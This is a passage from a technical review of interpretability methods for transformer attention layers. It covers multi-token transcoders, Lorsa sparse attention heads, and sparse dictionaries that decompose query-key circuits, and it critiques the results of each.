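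In a second, quantitative test, they trained a single encoder with two decoders, one for an SAE and one for a single-head MTC. They blocked the MTC's gradients from reaching the encoder, so only the SAE's objective could influence which features existed. The comparison was with ordinary single-head MTCs, so both sides had the same restriction on heads.

The jointly trained version did somewhat better when very few features were active and the error was high. Otherwise it was comparable or substantially worse. Its features were also much harder to interpret and often attended broadly or mixed several meanings. Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the two sides are likely coupled and that researchers should study them together.

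That seems a reasonable choice of method, but the test can't quite establish coupling. An SAE also has to represent information that the attention layer never moves. Features for that information raise L0 without helping to predict the layer's output, so the SAE encoder would be at a disadvantage even if every moved feature could take any route. The result may partly reflect the benefit of knowing which information attention uses, whatever path that information takes.

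### Features with nearly the same loadings

Features with the same loadings share an attention pattern and can differ only in what they move. Because each MTC feature has only one output direction, a group of these features may be one larger unit that the MTC has split. If attention consisted only of narrow behaviours like skip trigrams and broad ones like induction, there should be many small groups and a few large ones, with little in between.

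To look for this, Jermyn and colleagues grouped the loading vectors with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number $k$ of clusters around their centres. Several clusters made sense. One contained features that track the current token's place in a sentence or clause, another contained features that seemed to help predict delimiters, and a third contained features that performed induction in code.

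The sizes followed a smooth power law over many orders of magnitude of $k$ rather than falling into two populations. Larger clusters were steadily rarer, and no size was typical. Jermyn and colleagues take this as a sign that attention behaviours form a continuum, from narrow ones that move a single direction to broad ones that move a large part of the residual stream.

However, hundreds of features can point in different directions within the 64 dimensions of a typical head, so a large cluster may reflect how finely the MTC divided a space as well as how many dimensions that space has. A cluster can also combine unrelated behaviours. For example, the three behaviours of the polysemantic line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku would have the same loadings if they relied on that head alone. Clustering by loadings would then group them together, even though the encoder could still distinguish them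 by their source tokens.

Jermyn and colleagues still saw value in MTCs whose features have a range of dimensions, but listed this only as a possible next step.

### Two layers at once

If a computation extends over several layers, an MTC trained on one layer captures only part of it, which could also blur the clusters. Jermyn and colleagues approached this problem with a simpler tool, an SAE trained on the concatenated value vectors of many heads.

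They trained one such SAE on layer 4 of the 18-layer model, one on layer 10 and one on both layers together. These layers had the clearest induction heads. To make the comparison fair, they added the L0 values of the two separate SAEs, because the joint SAE has to describe the same activations with a single set of features. The joint SAE needed roughly half the L0 to reach the same error, and its normalised error was roughly 0.3 lower at the same L0. They consider this significant evidence that attention representations span layers.

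Jermyn and colleagues combined the errors of the separate SAEs by summing them and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$. If normalised error means squared error divided by variance, the errors of two layers with equal variance should be averaged, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2 makes the separate SAEs look 41% worse than they are. The factor would be correct if the errors were ratios of lengths and were combined as the root of the summed squares. Their brief description fits either reading, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

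It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from attention. L0 would halve if every active feature in layer 4 had a partner in layer 10, because one joint feature could then replace two. Such partners could exist simply because both layers read the same residual stream. If the stream encodes at layer 4 that the current token is "Potter", it probably still does at layer 10, and the value vectors in both layers can contain this information even if their heads send it to different places for different purposes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two layers share representations, but weaker evidence that their heads carry out one computation together. Running the same comparison on the residual stream would help show whether they do.

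The two-layer SAE did resolve the concern about blurred clusters, at least for this pair of layers. Jermyn and colleagues used the decoder to compute head loadings for its features, clustered them as before, and again found a power law with no separate populations.

### Patterns borrowed from the model

The MTC formula contains the original heads' patterns, $A^h_{t,s}$, so a researcher has to run the original layer on a new text before running the MTC. An MTC can therefore show that a feature moved from one token to another and which patterns it followed, but it can't predict where the layer will attend or explain why.

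Jermyn and colleagues consider this acceptable in many cases, because people can often understand a feature from the tokens it connects. They give multiple-choice questions as a counterexample. To answer one, the model has to attend to one of the options, and all the interesting logic is in that choice. An MTC could show information about option B moving to the end of the prompt, but explaining the answer also requires knowing why the model didn't choose option C. They therefore began separate work on the queries and keys, called QK diagonalization.

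Borrowed patterns also limit which computations an MTC can separate. In the earlier example with three trigrams and two heads, head 1 attends to the source from destinations 1 and 3, and head 2 attends to it from destinations 2 and 3. A feature with loadings $a$ and $b$ then has the following weights on the source:

| Destination | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ |
| 2 | $b$ |
| 3 | $a + b$ |

A feature for the third trigram alone would need $a$ and $b$ to be zero but $a + b$ to be positive, which is impossible. The MTC can still match the layer's output, but only by adding features that cancel at some destinations, much as the heads do. A mix of patterns can add or subtract the heads' patterns, but it can't impose a condition that requires both heads at once. If superposition in real layers depends on conditions like this, an MTC could fit the layer well and still leave the superposition in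 place.

### Later use

The team planned a cross-layer version of the MTC that might replace both the cross-layer transcoders and the attention output SAEs in their attribution graphs. A later paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), explains why MTCs are attractive for this purpose. Information travelling between two distant features can pass through any one of the heads, or bypass them all, in each layer on the way. With ten layers of 12 heads, there are $13^{10}$ paths, or about 138 billion. An MTC feature passes through heads in only one layer, so the number of paths stays manageable.

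Kamath and colleagues experimented with MTCs but chose SAEs on the residual stream instead. Both MTCs and attention output SAEs accumulated errors in the residual stream from layer to layer, until the graphs mostly attributed effects to "error nodes", which stand for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. SAEs on the residual stream avoid this build-up, but they make the steps through MLP layers nonlinear and possibly specific to one prompt. Kamath and colleagues give no separate figures for MTCs, but their unfavorable result is still the most informative practical test of MTCs so far.

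No independent group appears to have replicated the MTC results, and no post title on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread up to July 2026 suggests a follow-up. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), from another group, uses a transcoder with nearly the opposite design. It has a separate encoder for each head of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to keep the features of different heads from becoming entangled. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model features, has added attention to its circuit graphs for the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, but it uses the sparse replacement layers of He and colleagues rather than MTCs.

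## Replacing the layer with many small sparse heads

A multi-token transcoder uses the original layer's attention patterns, so it can't explain why the layer attends where it does. A replacement layer that computes its own queries and keys might explain this, if it imitates the original well and its heads are simple enough to read. Gated attention blocks did this for toy models. Two groups have tried it on real language models, using many more heads than the original layer and keeping each head simple.

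### Anthropic's attention replacement layer

Jermyn and colleagues tried this before they turned to multi-token transcoders. They gave a wide attention layer the same input as a layer of the original model and trained it to minimise the squared error between the two outputs. Each head of the wide layer was supposed to be one unit. To keep the heads simple they added a penalty, which can be written as a sum over heads:

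$$\sum_h \Big[\, \|W_{QK}^h\|_* \; \|W_{OV}^h\|_* \Big]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

The double bars stand for the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. A matrix that acts with strength 1 along one direction has a nuclear norm of 1, and a matrix that acts with strength 1 along each of ten directions has a nuclear norm of 10.

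The exponent determines when splitting a head lowers the penalty. Suppose a layer has either ten independent skip trigrams or one induction behaviour that matches along ten directions and copies along ten others. With $\beta = 0.75$ and every strength equal to 1, the penalties are as follows:

| Arrangement | Ten skip trigrams | Induction |
|---|---|---|
| One head | $100^{0.75} \approx 31.6$ | $100^{0.75} \approx 31.6$ |
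| Ten heads with one output direction each | 10 | $10 \times 10^{0.75} \approx 56.2$ |
| A hundred heads of rank one | Not needed | 100 |

The penalty is lowest when the skip trigrams are split across ten heads and induction is kept in one. Each skip trigram pairs one match with one output, so a rank-one head is enough. In induction, any match can go with any copied token, so a head that copies only one direction still needs the whole matching circuit. At $\beta = 1/2$, splitting the skip trigrams would no longer reduce the penalty, and at $\beta = 1$, a hundred rank-one heads would have no higher penalty than one induction head, so $\beta$ has to lie between $1/2$ and $1$. Jermyn and colleagues add the condition that matching and copying use mostly separate subspaces, as they do in a textbook induction head.

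Nuclear norms take a lot of computation during training, but penalising the squared entries of the query and key matrices has the same effect as penalising the nuclear norm of $W_{QK}$ and takes much less. This works because $W_{QK}$ is the product of the two matrices, and the smallest possible sum of their squared entries for a given product is twice the nuclear norm of that product.

The team found heads for specific skip trigrams and heads that appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. They think the most likely reason is that they hadn't optimised the training well. Scaling to large numbers of heads was difficult, the loss had many adjustable parts, and they had no clear measure for comparing versions. That explanation is plausible but untested, and the original layer might also not divide as neatly as the penalty assumes. Without a well-trained replacement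 layer, it's hard to tell whether the training or the assumption is at fault. Jermyn and colleagues still believe the approach can probably work, though not easily, and moved on to simpler experiments.

### How Lorsa works

He and colleagues at Fudan University's OpenMOSS team released a first version of Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, in April 2025 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Lorsa avoids having to choose a penalty by giving every head a rank-one OV circuit and allowing only a fixed number of heads to be active at each position.

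A Lorsa head $i$ reads one direction $w_v^i$ of the residual stream and writes one direction $w_o^i$. Its activation at position $t$ is a single number, and the layer's output is a sum over the selected heads:

$$z^i_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^{q(i)}_{t,s}\,(w_v^i \cdot x_s), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \sum_{i \in S_t} z^i_t\, w_o^i$$

Here $q(i)$ is the QK circuit that head $i$ uses, and $S_t$ contains the $K$ heads with the largest activations at position $t$. The training loss is the mean squared error between $\hat{y}_t$ and the original layer's output. It needs no sparsity term because $K$ is fixed.

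He and colleagues would have liked rank-one QK circuits too, but the fit became much worse when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. They suggest that deciding where to attend may need many dimensions even when the information moved has only one. They therefore kept the full size and made groups of Lorsa heads share one QK circuit:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
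| Heads in the original layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads sharing each circuit | 64 | 128 |
| Lorsa heads active per position | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

They trained one Lorsa for every layer of both models, on 800 million tokens per model.

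Lorsa has 500 to 1,000 times as many heads as the original layer but only eight times as many attention patterns. An ordinary head with 64 dimensions can be rewritten exactly as 64 rank-one heads that share a pattern. A group of Lorsa heads that share a pattern is therefore much like an ordinary head whose output directions can be switched on and off separately, as He and colleagues point out.

The extra patterns still matter for shared computations. In the toy example with three trigrams and two heads, no mix of the two original patterns could isolate the third trigram. A Lorsa head can learn a new pattern that attends to the source only from the third destination, so it could represent that trigram by itself.

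He and colleagues compared three versions of Lorsa to find out whether it simply copies the original attention patterns. The unexplained variance in the layer's output was 11.3% with randomly initialised QK weights, 11.2% when training started from the original QK weights, and 12.4% when the original weights were kept fixed. They conclude that Lorsa learns something about where to attend that the original QK weights don't contain.

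When the QK weights are fixed, every Lorsa head has to use the pattern of a single original head, like a feature in a single-head multi-token transcoder, but the unexplained variance is only about a tenth higher than with trainable weights. At this level of sparsity, most of what Lorsa captures doesn't seem to require new patterns. Jermyn and colleagues found a larger difference when they tied features to single heads, but they measured it by the number of active features at equal error, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

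### Finer versions of known heads

On Pythia-160M, He and colleagues used path patching to find Lorsa heads that matter for specific tasks. They found versions of several known head types, including induction heads, name movers and successor heads, which continue sequences such as "one, two". Earlier researchers had found that successor heads in ordinary layers also handle acronyms, copying and number comparisons. In Lorsa, one head attends to the previous number and predicts the next, while other heads handle abbreviations in parentheses.

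One induction head in layer 5 handles only the word "you". It reads the information that a token is "you" or "your" and raises the logits of various forms of "you". Its query depends on the current token and its key on the preceding one, which is usually a word that often comes before "you", such as "thank" or "with". Other Lorsa heads perform induction for last names, abbreviations or Italian text.

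These heads are easier to describe than an ordinary induction head, but Lorsa has to split induction into many heads because each head has only one output direction, just as SAEs and multi-token transcoders split it into many features. Anthropic's penalty would have kept induction together. The shared QK circuits might help to regroup the pieces, and Lorsa heads in the same group often have related functions. But He and colleagues also found groups whose heads had no clear connection in meaning.

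The figures here are from the April 2025 version. The abstract of the ICLR version has the same main conclusions and adds a new type of head, subtoken induction heads, which continue repeated text at the level of characters rather than tokens. This could help when a tokenizer splits a word differently the second time it appears. The abstract also repeats the claim that Lorsa is better than SAEs for finding circuits, but omits the earlier statement that this is especially true for features that several original heads compute together.

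### Arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B

The clearest new finding concerns prompts such as "36+62=". For this prompt, He and colleagues found six Lorsa heads in layers 15 and 16 that move information about the two numbers to the last position. To find out what each head responds to, they recorded its activity on a grid of 100 by 100 possible additions:

| First number | Second number |
|---|---|
| Between 27 and 43 | Between 55 and 99 |
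| Last digit 4, 5 or 6 | Between 38 and 63 |
| Last digit 6, 7 or 8 | Last digit 2 |

Each set of three heads identifies a number that none of them identifies alone. The only number from 27 to 43 whose last digit satisfies both conditions is 36, and the only number from 55 to 63 that ends in 2 is 62. The heads therefore split the task into rough size and last digit. He and colleagues note that similar rules of thumb appear in SAE features and in earlier studies of neurons.

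The labels are less consistent across operations. The head that responds in addition when the second number ends in 2 responds in multiplication only when the second number is 2 or 12. In subtraction, it responds when the smaller number ends in 2. Another head has no recognisable role in addition or subtraction, but in multiplication it responds when the second number is 3, 6, 30 or 60. Testing only additions would have missed this role, much as testing ordinary heads on one type of prompt gives incomplete labels.

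Llama-3.1-8B also has Lorsa heads in which all later tokens in a sentence attend to keywords on one topic, such as the presidency. He et al. hypothesize that these heads keep the topic available for later predictions.

### Are the new heads easier to interpret?

Hand-picked examples may not be typical, so He and colleagues also used automated interpretability on Pythia-160M. OpenAI's GPT-4o read eight texts on which a Lorsa head was most active and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the head's activity on four more such texts and four random ones. The score measured how accurate these predictions were. In a second version, GPT-4o explained and predicted which earlier tokens contributed to the activation.

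He et al. compared Lorsa heads with features from attention output SAEs of the same size, using 100 of each per layer. In the 24 comparisons, covering 12 layers and both versions of the test, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and SAEs in three, while 15 showed no significant difference. At a 5% significance level, about one of 24 comparisons would appear significant by chance, so six to three is close to a tie. Scores for both methods fell in later layers.

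A tie is a reasonable result for Lorsa because predicting the layer's output is harder than rebuilding it. Each Lorsa head also has just one attention pattern, so one can see which tokens it draws on without adding up contributions from several original heads. However, most Lorsa heads were inactive despite a search for better training settings, and most SAE features were inactive too, so the number of useful units is much smaller than the dictionary size.

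### How many units are spread over several heads?

He et al. write in their main text that about 25% of the Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads, but the breakdown in the appendix they cite for this implies about half. In Pythia-160M, about half of the Lorsa heads come mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. The 25% may refer only to those that come from exactly two.

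To get these numbers, they wrote each original head's output as a combination of the Lorsa heads' outputs. The coefficients measure how much the original head contributes to each Lorsa head. They averaged these coefficients over more than a million tokens, then counted how many original heads it takes to account for more than 90% of a Lorsa head's total.

The count depends partly on the threshold. A Lorsa head that gets 88% from one original head and 12% from another counts as spread over two, although most people would probably assign it to the first. Averaging also hides whether the heads contribute on the same texts or on different ones, as it did for the "Which" feature.

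The method can also find sharing when a learned direction is slightly wrong. Suppose two active Lorsa heads write $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, while two original heads write $(1, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, 0)$. Both pairs add up to $(1.8, 0.6)$, so the Lorsa heads reproduce the original output exactly. But the output of the first original head equals 0.2 times the first Lorsa output plus all of the second. The first Lorsa head therefore gets 20% of its output from one original head and 80% from the other, and counts as spread over two. Yet each original head wrote only one direction, and a different pair of Lorsa heads could have matched them one to one. Running the same count on a model known to have no shared computations would show how much false sharing the method finds.

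Some of the sharing is probably real. The induction head for "you" draws almost equally on original heads 5.0 and 5.7, and path patching identified both as induction heads. But each of the two can be understood by itself, so this is closer to two heads doing the same job than to a computation that makes sense only when they are studied together. The number of Lorsa heads also doesn't show that the layer has more computations than heads, because that number was fixed before training.

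### Does a good imitation show how the layer works?

The match with known head types is the best evidence that Lorsa reflects the original layer. The loss has no term for induction or successors, yet Lorsa learned heads for both. A replacement with completely wrong attention patterns also seems unlikely to produce the right output on ordinary text.

The path patching experiments remove what a Lorsa head writes and measure the effect on the model's prediction. A large effect shows that the model uses the information along the direction the head writes to, but it doesn't show that the original layer selected the source token with the same queries and keys, because the experiment tests only the head's output.

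The fit has the same limitation. Training reached almost the same error from randomly initialised QK weights (11.3%) as from weights copied from the original model (11.2%). Comparing the heads from the two runs would be more informative than comparing their errors. If the heads matched, that would be good evidence that they reflect something in the model, but if they differed, we couldn't use the error to determine which set, if either, the original layer uses.

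*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a study of MLP layers, suggests a stricter standard. It distinguishes a good reconstruction of a layer's output from a good replacement for the layer. With a good replacement, the whole model should make the same predictions, and the replacement should respond to changes in the same way as the original layer. For Lorsa, one could change a token in the text and check whether the original layer's output changes in the same way as the Lorsa heads' output. One could also remove the two original heads behind the unit for "you" and test whether that unit's contribution disappears.

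He and colleagues found that Lorsa and SAEs tend to fail in the same layers, on the same tokens and, to some extent, in the same direction, although Lorsa's errors are usually larger. They suggest that both methods may miss very rare features, or parts of the output that aren't sparse or linear. Lorsa's larger errors could come from what both methods miss or from computations that its heads don't reproduce.

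Another approach changes the model itself instead of imitating it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's attention patterns sparse. Accounting for 90% of the attribution in a GPT-2 model trained this way took, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions than in the ordinary model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", one part of the circuit involved five heads instead of more than forty. The heads in such an explanation are the ones that compute the answer in the altered model, but the original model may have computed it differently.

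### Why a Lorsa head attends where it does

Lorsa computes its own attention patterns, but that alone doesn't explain them, because each score still comes from queries and keys with 64 or 128 dimensions. He and colleagues call the shared, high-dimensional QK circuits a significant limitation that raises doubts about whether Lorsa heads can be understood independently.

To describe a QK circuit, they train SAEs on the layer's input and remove one feature at a time, once from the query and once from the keys. After each removal they measure how much the attention pattern changes, and keep the largest change over a million tokens. With this method they found that the "you" head's keys depend on features for the preceding token. But a maximum can come from a single unusual token, so a feature can rank high without mattering often. Removing features from the query and the keys separately also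 doesn't show which query feature must be paired with which key feature for the head to attend.

He and colleagues also hoped to find Lorsa heads that build on one another across layers, as an induction head builds on a previous-token head. Their early attempts on the language models failed, but they did better with a small two-layer transformer, replacing its attention layers with Lorsa and its MLP layers with transcoders. They multiplied features through the QK circuits to find the pairs that contributed most to the attention scores, which let them trace a complete induction circuit. In the April 2025 version, they say the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour, but in the ICLR abstract they describe the attempt as a success that revealed clean circuits.

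### Complete replacement models

OpenMOSS has since applied the same combination to Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that circuit tracing with transcoders alone treats attention patterns as constants, a gap this combination addresses.

The team calls the result a complete replacement model. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia users could generate graphs with it. The graphs show Lorsa heads as nodes next to the transcoder features. For each Lorsa head, the graph lists the individual features that contribute most to its attention and the most important query-key feature pairs. This goes further than the separate lists in the April 2025 paper and at least partly explains why a head attends from one position to another.

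The announcement presents the graphs as a tool and gives no figures for how closely the complete replacement model matches Qwen3-1.7B. Such figures would be useful because errors can build up when every layer is an approximation, as Kamath and colleagues found with multi-token transcoders.

It is also unclear how well these newer versions separate shared computations. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, the current documentation, strongly recommends starting from the original layer's weights, which should keep the new attention patterns closer to the old ones. Its example for Qwen3-1.7B has 65,536 Lorsa heads but only 16 QK circuits, the same as the number of heads in the original layer. With that setting, Lorsa can still divide up what a head moves, but it has no additional attention patterns for separating computations that share heads. The documentation allows more QK circuits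 and calls a larger number a natural starting point, though this adds parameters.

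## Sparse dictionaries for queries and keys

To explain why a head, including a Lorsa head, attends to one token and not another, researchers have to split its queries and keys into recognisable parts. Sparse autoencoders split attention outputs fairly well but work badly on queries and keys. In the two main attempts to build a dictionary for queries and keys, researchers therefore trained it to match the attention pattern instead of reconstructing the vectors.

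### What an ordinary autoencoder would miss

A query affects attention only through its dot products with keys, so listing the features in a query and a key doesn't explain why the head attends. Suppose the query contains "the current token is a title" and "the sentence is a question", and the key contains "this token is a first name". Either query feature could be responsible for the attention, and the lists would be the same in both cases. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, call this problem bilinearity.

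They also describe attention-irrelevant variance, which is variation in queries and keys that has almost no effect on the pattern. Much of it disappears in the softmax. Suppose the true scores for four positions are 8, 6, −2 and −5, which give weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and almost nothing for the other two. Two imperfect reconstructions show the problem:

| Reconstructed scores | Squared error | Weights | KL divergence |
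|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 1, −2 | 18 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.0007 |
| 7, 7, −2, −5 | 2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.33 |

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The second reconstruction has one-ninth the squared error of the first, but it gets the attention pattern badly wrong. An autoencoder measures its error on the vectors rather than the scores, but it has the same weakness because it uses features to represent differences between keys that don't affect the head's attention pattern.

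Irrelevant variance also comes from the residual stream, which carries information that only later layers use. Unless every head's query and key matrices discard this information, some of it ends up in the queries and keys.

Wynroe and Sharkey briefly tried training dictionaries on ordinary reconstruction, and needed about 16,000 features to get comparably accurate attention patterns. The method they adopted used 2,400 each for queries and keys. The comparison is rough because they had probably not optimised the ordinary dictionaries well, but such a large gap suggests that much of the variance in queries and keys is irrelevant to the attention pattern.

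### A score as a sum over feature pairs

Suppose one dictionary describes the query of head $h$ at position $t$, and another describes its key at position $s$:

$$q^h_t \approx \sum_i f_i(t)\, a^h_i + b^h_Q, \qquad k^h_s \approx \sum_j g_j(s)\, c^h_j + b^h_K$$

Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the activations of query feature $i$ and key feature $j$. The vectors $a^h_i$ and $c^h_j$ are their directions in head $h$, and the two $b$ terms are constants. Multiplying out the dot product gives

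$$z^h_{t,s} \approx \sum_i \sum_j f_i(t)\, g_j(s)\, (a^h_i \cdot c^h_j) + \sum_j g_j(s)\, (b^h_Q \cdot c^h_j) + \sum_i f_i(t)\, (a^h_i \cdot b^h_K) + b^h_Q \cdot b^h_K$$

The double sum has one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. Each term is the product of the two activations and a fixed strength, $a^h_i \cdot c^h_j$. The sum over key features alone raises some tokens' scores for every query. The last two terms don't depend on $s$, so they shift all of a query's scores equally and cancel in the softmax.

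For a small example, suppose the current token activates "title" at 2 and "question" at 1. The head compares two earlier tokens, "Sally", which activates "first name" at 3 and "capital letter" at 1, and "London", which activates only "capital letter", also at 1. The strengths are invented:

| Query feature | Key feature | Strength | Score for "Sally" | Score for "London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | First name | 1.5 | 9 | 0 |
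| Title | Capital letter | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Question | First name | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Question | Capital letter | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 8.7 | 1.2 |

The head attends almost entirely to "Sally", mainly because of the title and first-name pair. The capital-letter pairs add 1.2 to both tokens' scores, so they don't explain the difference in attention.

The expansion works for any dictionary that splits the layer's input into a sum. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives the expansion for a six-layer transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello, using features from the outputs of earlier layers. Kamath and colleagues later applied it to features of the residual stream.

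The number of terms is the main obstacle. With 20 active features on each side, every pair of positions has 400 terms per head, and the dictionary has millions of possible feature pairs. Wynroe and Sharkey designed their method to find the few that matter.

### Training on the attention pattern

Wynroe and Sharkey trained two encoder-decoders in parallel for each of layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. Both read the normalised residual stream at one position. One predicts the queries of all 12 heads at that position, and the other predicts their keys. A single feature can therefore affect several heads, with a separate direction for each.

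Write $D(q, k)$ for the KL divergence between the model's true pattern and the pattern computed from queries $q$ and keys $k$. With hats for reconstructions, and leaving out the weights on the terms, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = D(\hat q, \hat k) + D(\hat q, k) + D(q, \hat k) + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

The first term requires the reconstructed queries and keys to produce the right pattern together, but it doesn't determine their directions, because rotating all of a head's queries and keys in the same way leaves their dot products unchanged. The two mixed terms fix the directions by pairing each reconstruction with the model's original vectors. They also stabilised early training. Runs without them still converged, but more slowly and to a slightly higher error.

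The trained networks each had an L0 of 14 to 20. Their combined dictionary size and combined L0 were still smaller than those of the best ordinary SAEs on the residual stream at the same layers.

Wynroe and Sharkey tested the reconstructed patterns by substituting them for the true ones in the running model. This recovered almost all of the performance that the model loses when its patterns are zeroed. However, zeroing the patterns does little damage compared with removing other components, so the test doesn't separate good reconstructions from mediocre ones very well. The reconstructed patterns also looked right by eye, apart from small discrepancies where a head spread its attention over many tokens.

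### Finding the pairs that matter

The decoder directions already determine a strength for every pair of features in every head, $M_{ijh} = a^h_i \cdot c^h_j$. Wynroe and Sharkey give two reasons why simply keeping the pairs with the largest strengths would mislead. The strengths assume that both features are active at a standard size, but a feature might be active only weakly. Some pairs also never occur together in the right order, and a model could safely give such pairs similar directions to save space. These pairs would then have large strengths that never affect a score.

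Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, project individual features through a head's query and key weights without running the model on any text. This shows how a feature would change a query or a key, even when the feature has no obvious link to any token. But weights alone can't show which pairs of features occur together, so they can't solve this problem.

Wynroe and Sharkey therefore learned the selection from data. They gave each entry of $M$ a mask value $m_{ijh}$, starting at 1, and computed the scores from the masked array:

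$$\hat z^h_{t,s} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(t)\; m_{ijh}\, M_{ijh}\; g_j(s) + \sum_j g_j(s)\,(b^h_Q \cdot c^h_j)$$

They then trained the mask to match the true pattern, again by KL divergence, with a penalty that pushes mask values towards zero. The formula keeps only one of the expansion's three bias terms because the other two cancel in the softmax.

The array has 2,400 × 2,400 × 12 entries, or about 69 million. After masking, between 25,000 and 51,000 remained, which is less than 0.1%. Much of this reduction is easy, however, because most features in both dictionaries were dead:

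| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Entries between live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 905,472 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 482,304 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1,509,840 |

Wynroe and Sharkey estimate that the mask removed 80% to 90% of the entries between live features. The share calculated from the table is a little higher, between about 89% and 98%. Either figure measures the mask's effect better than the share removed from the full array.

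Roughly 80% to 95% of the features in each dictionary died. Wynroe and Sharkey think this may partly show that QK circuits use surprisingly few features. The number of live features hardly changed when they varied the dictionary size and other settings, which supports this explanation. But they did not use resampling, a common technique for reviving dead features, so a weakness shared by all the training runs could also have kept the number stable.

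The live features were active much more often than typical SAE features. With 14 to 20 features active at once and only 144 to 524 alive, the average live feature must be active on between 3% and 14% of tokens. Dictionary methods usually rely on features being rare because frequent features interfere with one another more. The high density is therefore a reason for caution, though at least one dense feature had a plausible function.

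### Names, months and the first token

Wynroe and Sharkey tested their method on the indirect-object circuit, where the answer was partly known. They looked for the feature pairs that explained most of the attention to names in head 10.0, a name mover, and head 10.7, a negative name mover. The same pair ranked first for both heads. Its key feature responds to names, most strongly at the last token of names that the tokenizer splits. Its query feature responds to prepositions and conjunctions, such as the "to" before the missing name in the original prompts.

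Another query feature leads the heads to names, but it responds to titles that a name should follow. Head 10.0 reacts more strongly to some of these query features than to others. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that this could explain why the model has so many apparently redundant name movers. "Moving names" might be several tasks, one for each reason to look for a name, and the heads might divide the tasks differently. This hypothesis is reasonable, but they didn't test it by removing the pairs, and they illustrate it with only a few features.

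The dense feature with a plausible function is a query feature. Wynroe and Sharkey could not tell what it represents from the texts that activate it most. But one of its strongest partners in the masked array is a key feature that is active only on the start-of-text token, and the pair affects several heads. The query feature therefore seems to direct attention to that token. Heads often attend there when they have nothing useful to move, so a feature that switches heads off in this way would need to be active often. Having pairs was useful here because the query feature made sense only together with its key feature.

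Other pairs came from random samples. In one, a query feature for months attends to numbers that could be the day of the month. Most of the sampled pairs seemed to make sense, but many features and pairs remained opaque. Wynroe and Sharkey warn that it is easy to see patterns in top examples that aren't there, especially when judging two features at once.

A commenter on the post also pointed out that GPT-2 adds information about position to the residual stream, so a feature may mix a token's position with its meaning. The commenter suggested checking how much of each feature's activity is explained by position alone. Models with rotary embeddings avoid this mixing, but the strength of a pair in these models depends on the distance between the tokens, so one fixed number per pair and head would not be enough.

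The method may also require a lot of computing resources for larger models because the mask starts from the full array. For a layer with 32 heads and 16,000 features on each side, that array would have about 8 billion entries.

### One key feature for each query feature

Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried to avoid the array altogether. Their method, QK diagonalization, sends a head's queries through one encoder and its keys through another, and lets query feature $i$ interact only with key feature $i$. In the simplest version,

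$$\hat z_{t,s} = \sum_i f_i(t)\, g_i(s)$$

In a table with query features as rows and key features as columns, only the diagonal pairs would be used, hence the name. Each matched pair is called a QK feature. A softmax turns the summed scores into an attention pattern, and training minimises the squared error between this pattern and the original. Separate penalties discourage query feature activity, key feature activity, and large products of the two.

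A diagonal dictionary pairs each query feature with one key feature. This makes an explanation shorter because a single pair is enough to explain why one token attends to another. But it can also require duplicate features. In Wynroe and Sharkey's results, the query features for prepositions and for titles both match the same key feature for names. A diagonal dictionary has to merge the two query features into one or learn the name feature twice.

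The formula above describes rank-one QK features, in which each side produces a single number. In the higher-rank version, each side produces a short vector, and the score is their dot product. Jermyn and colleagues also trained a multi-head version on all heads of a layer at once. Here a feature can read from the queries and keys of several heads, and a learned matrix of head weights determines how strongly it affects each head's pattern.

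*S³-Attention* (2026) uses a similar pairing. It trains an ordinary SAE on keys and reuses it for queries, so that both share the same feature numbers. Its purpose is to find relevant passages in long texts rather than to explain a head's attention pattern.

Jermyn and colleagues report "some signs of life" from the rank-one version, but they had difficulty getting the normalised error below about 0.25 while keeping L0 well under the number of dimensions in the head. A dictionary with as many active features as the head has dimensions would be no simpler than the head itself, because standard linear algebra already decomposes any head's QK matrix into a sum of at most that many rank-one terms.

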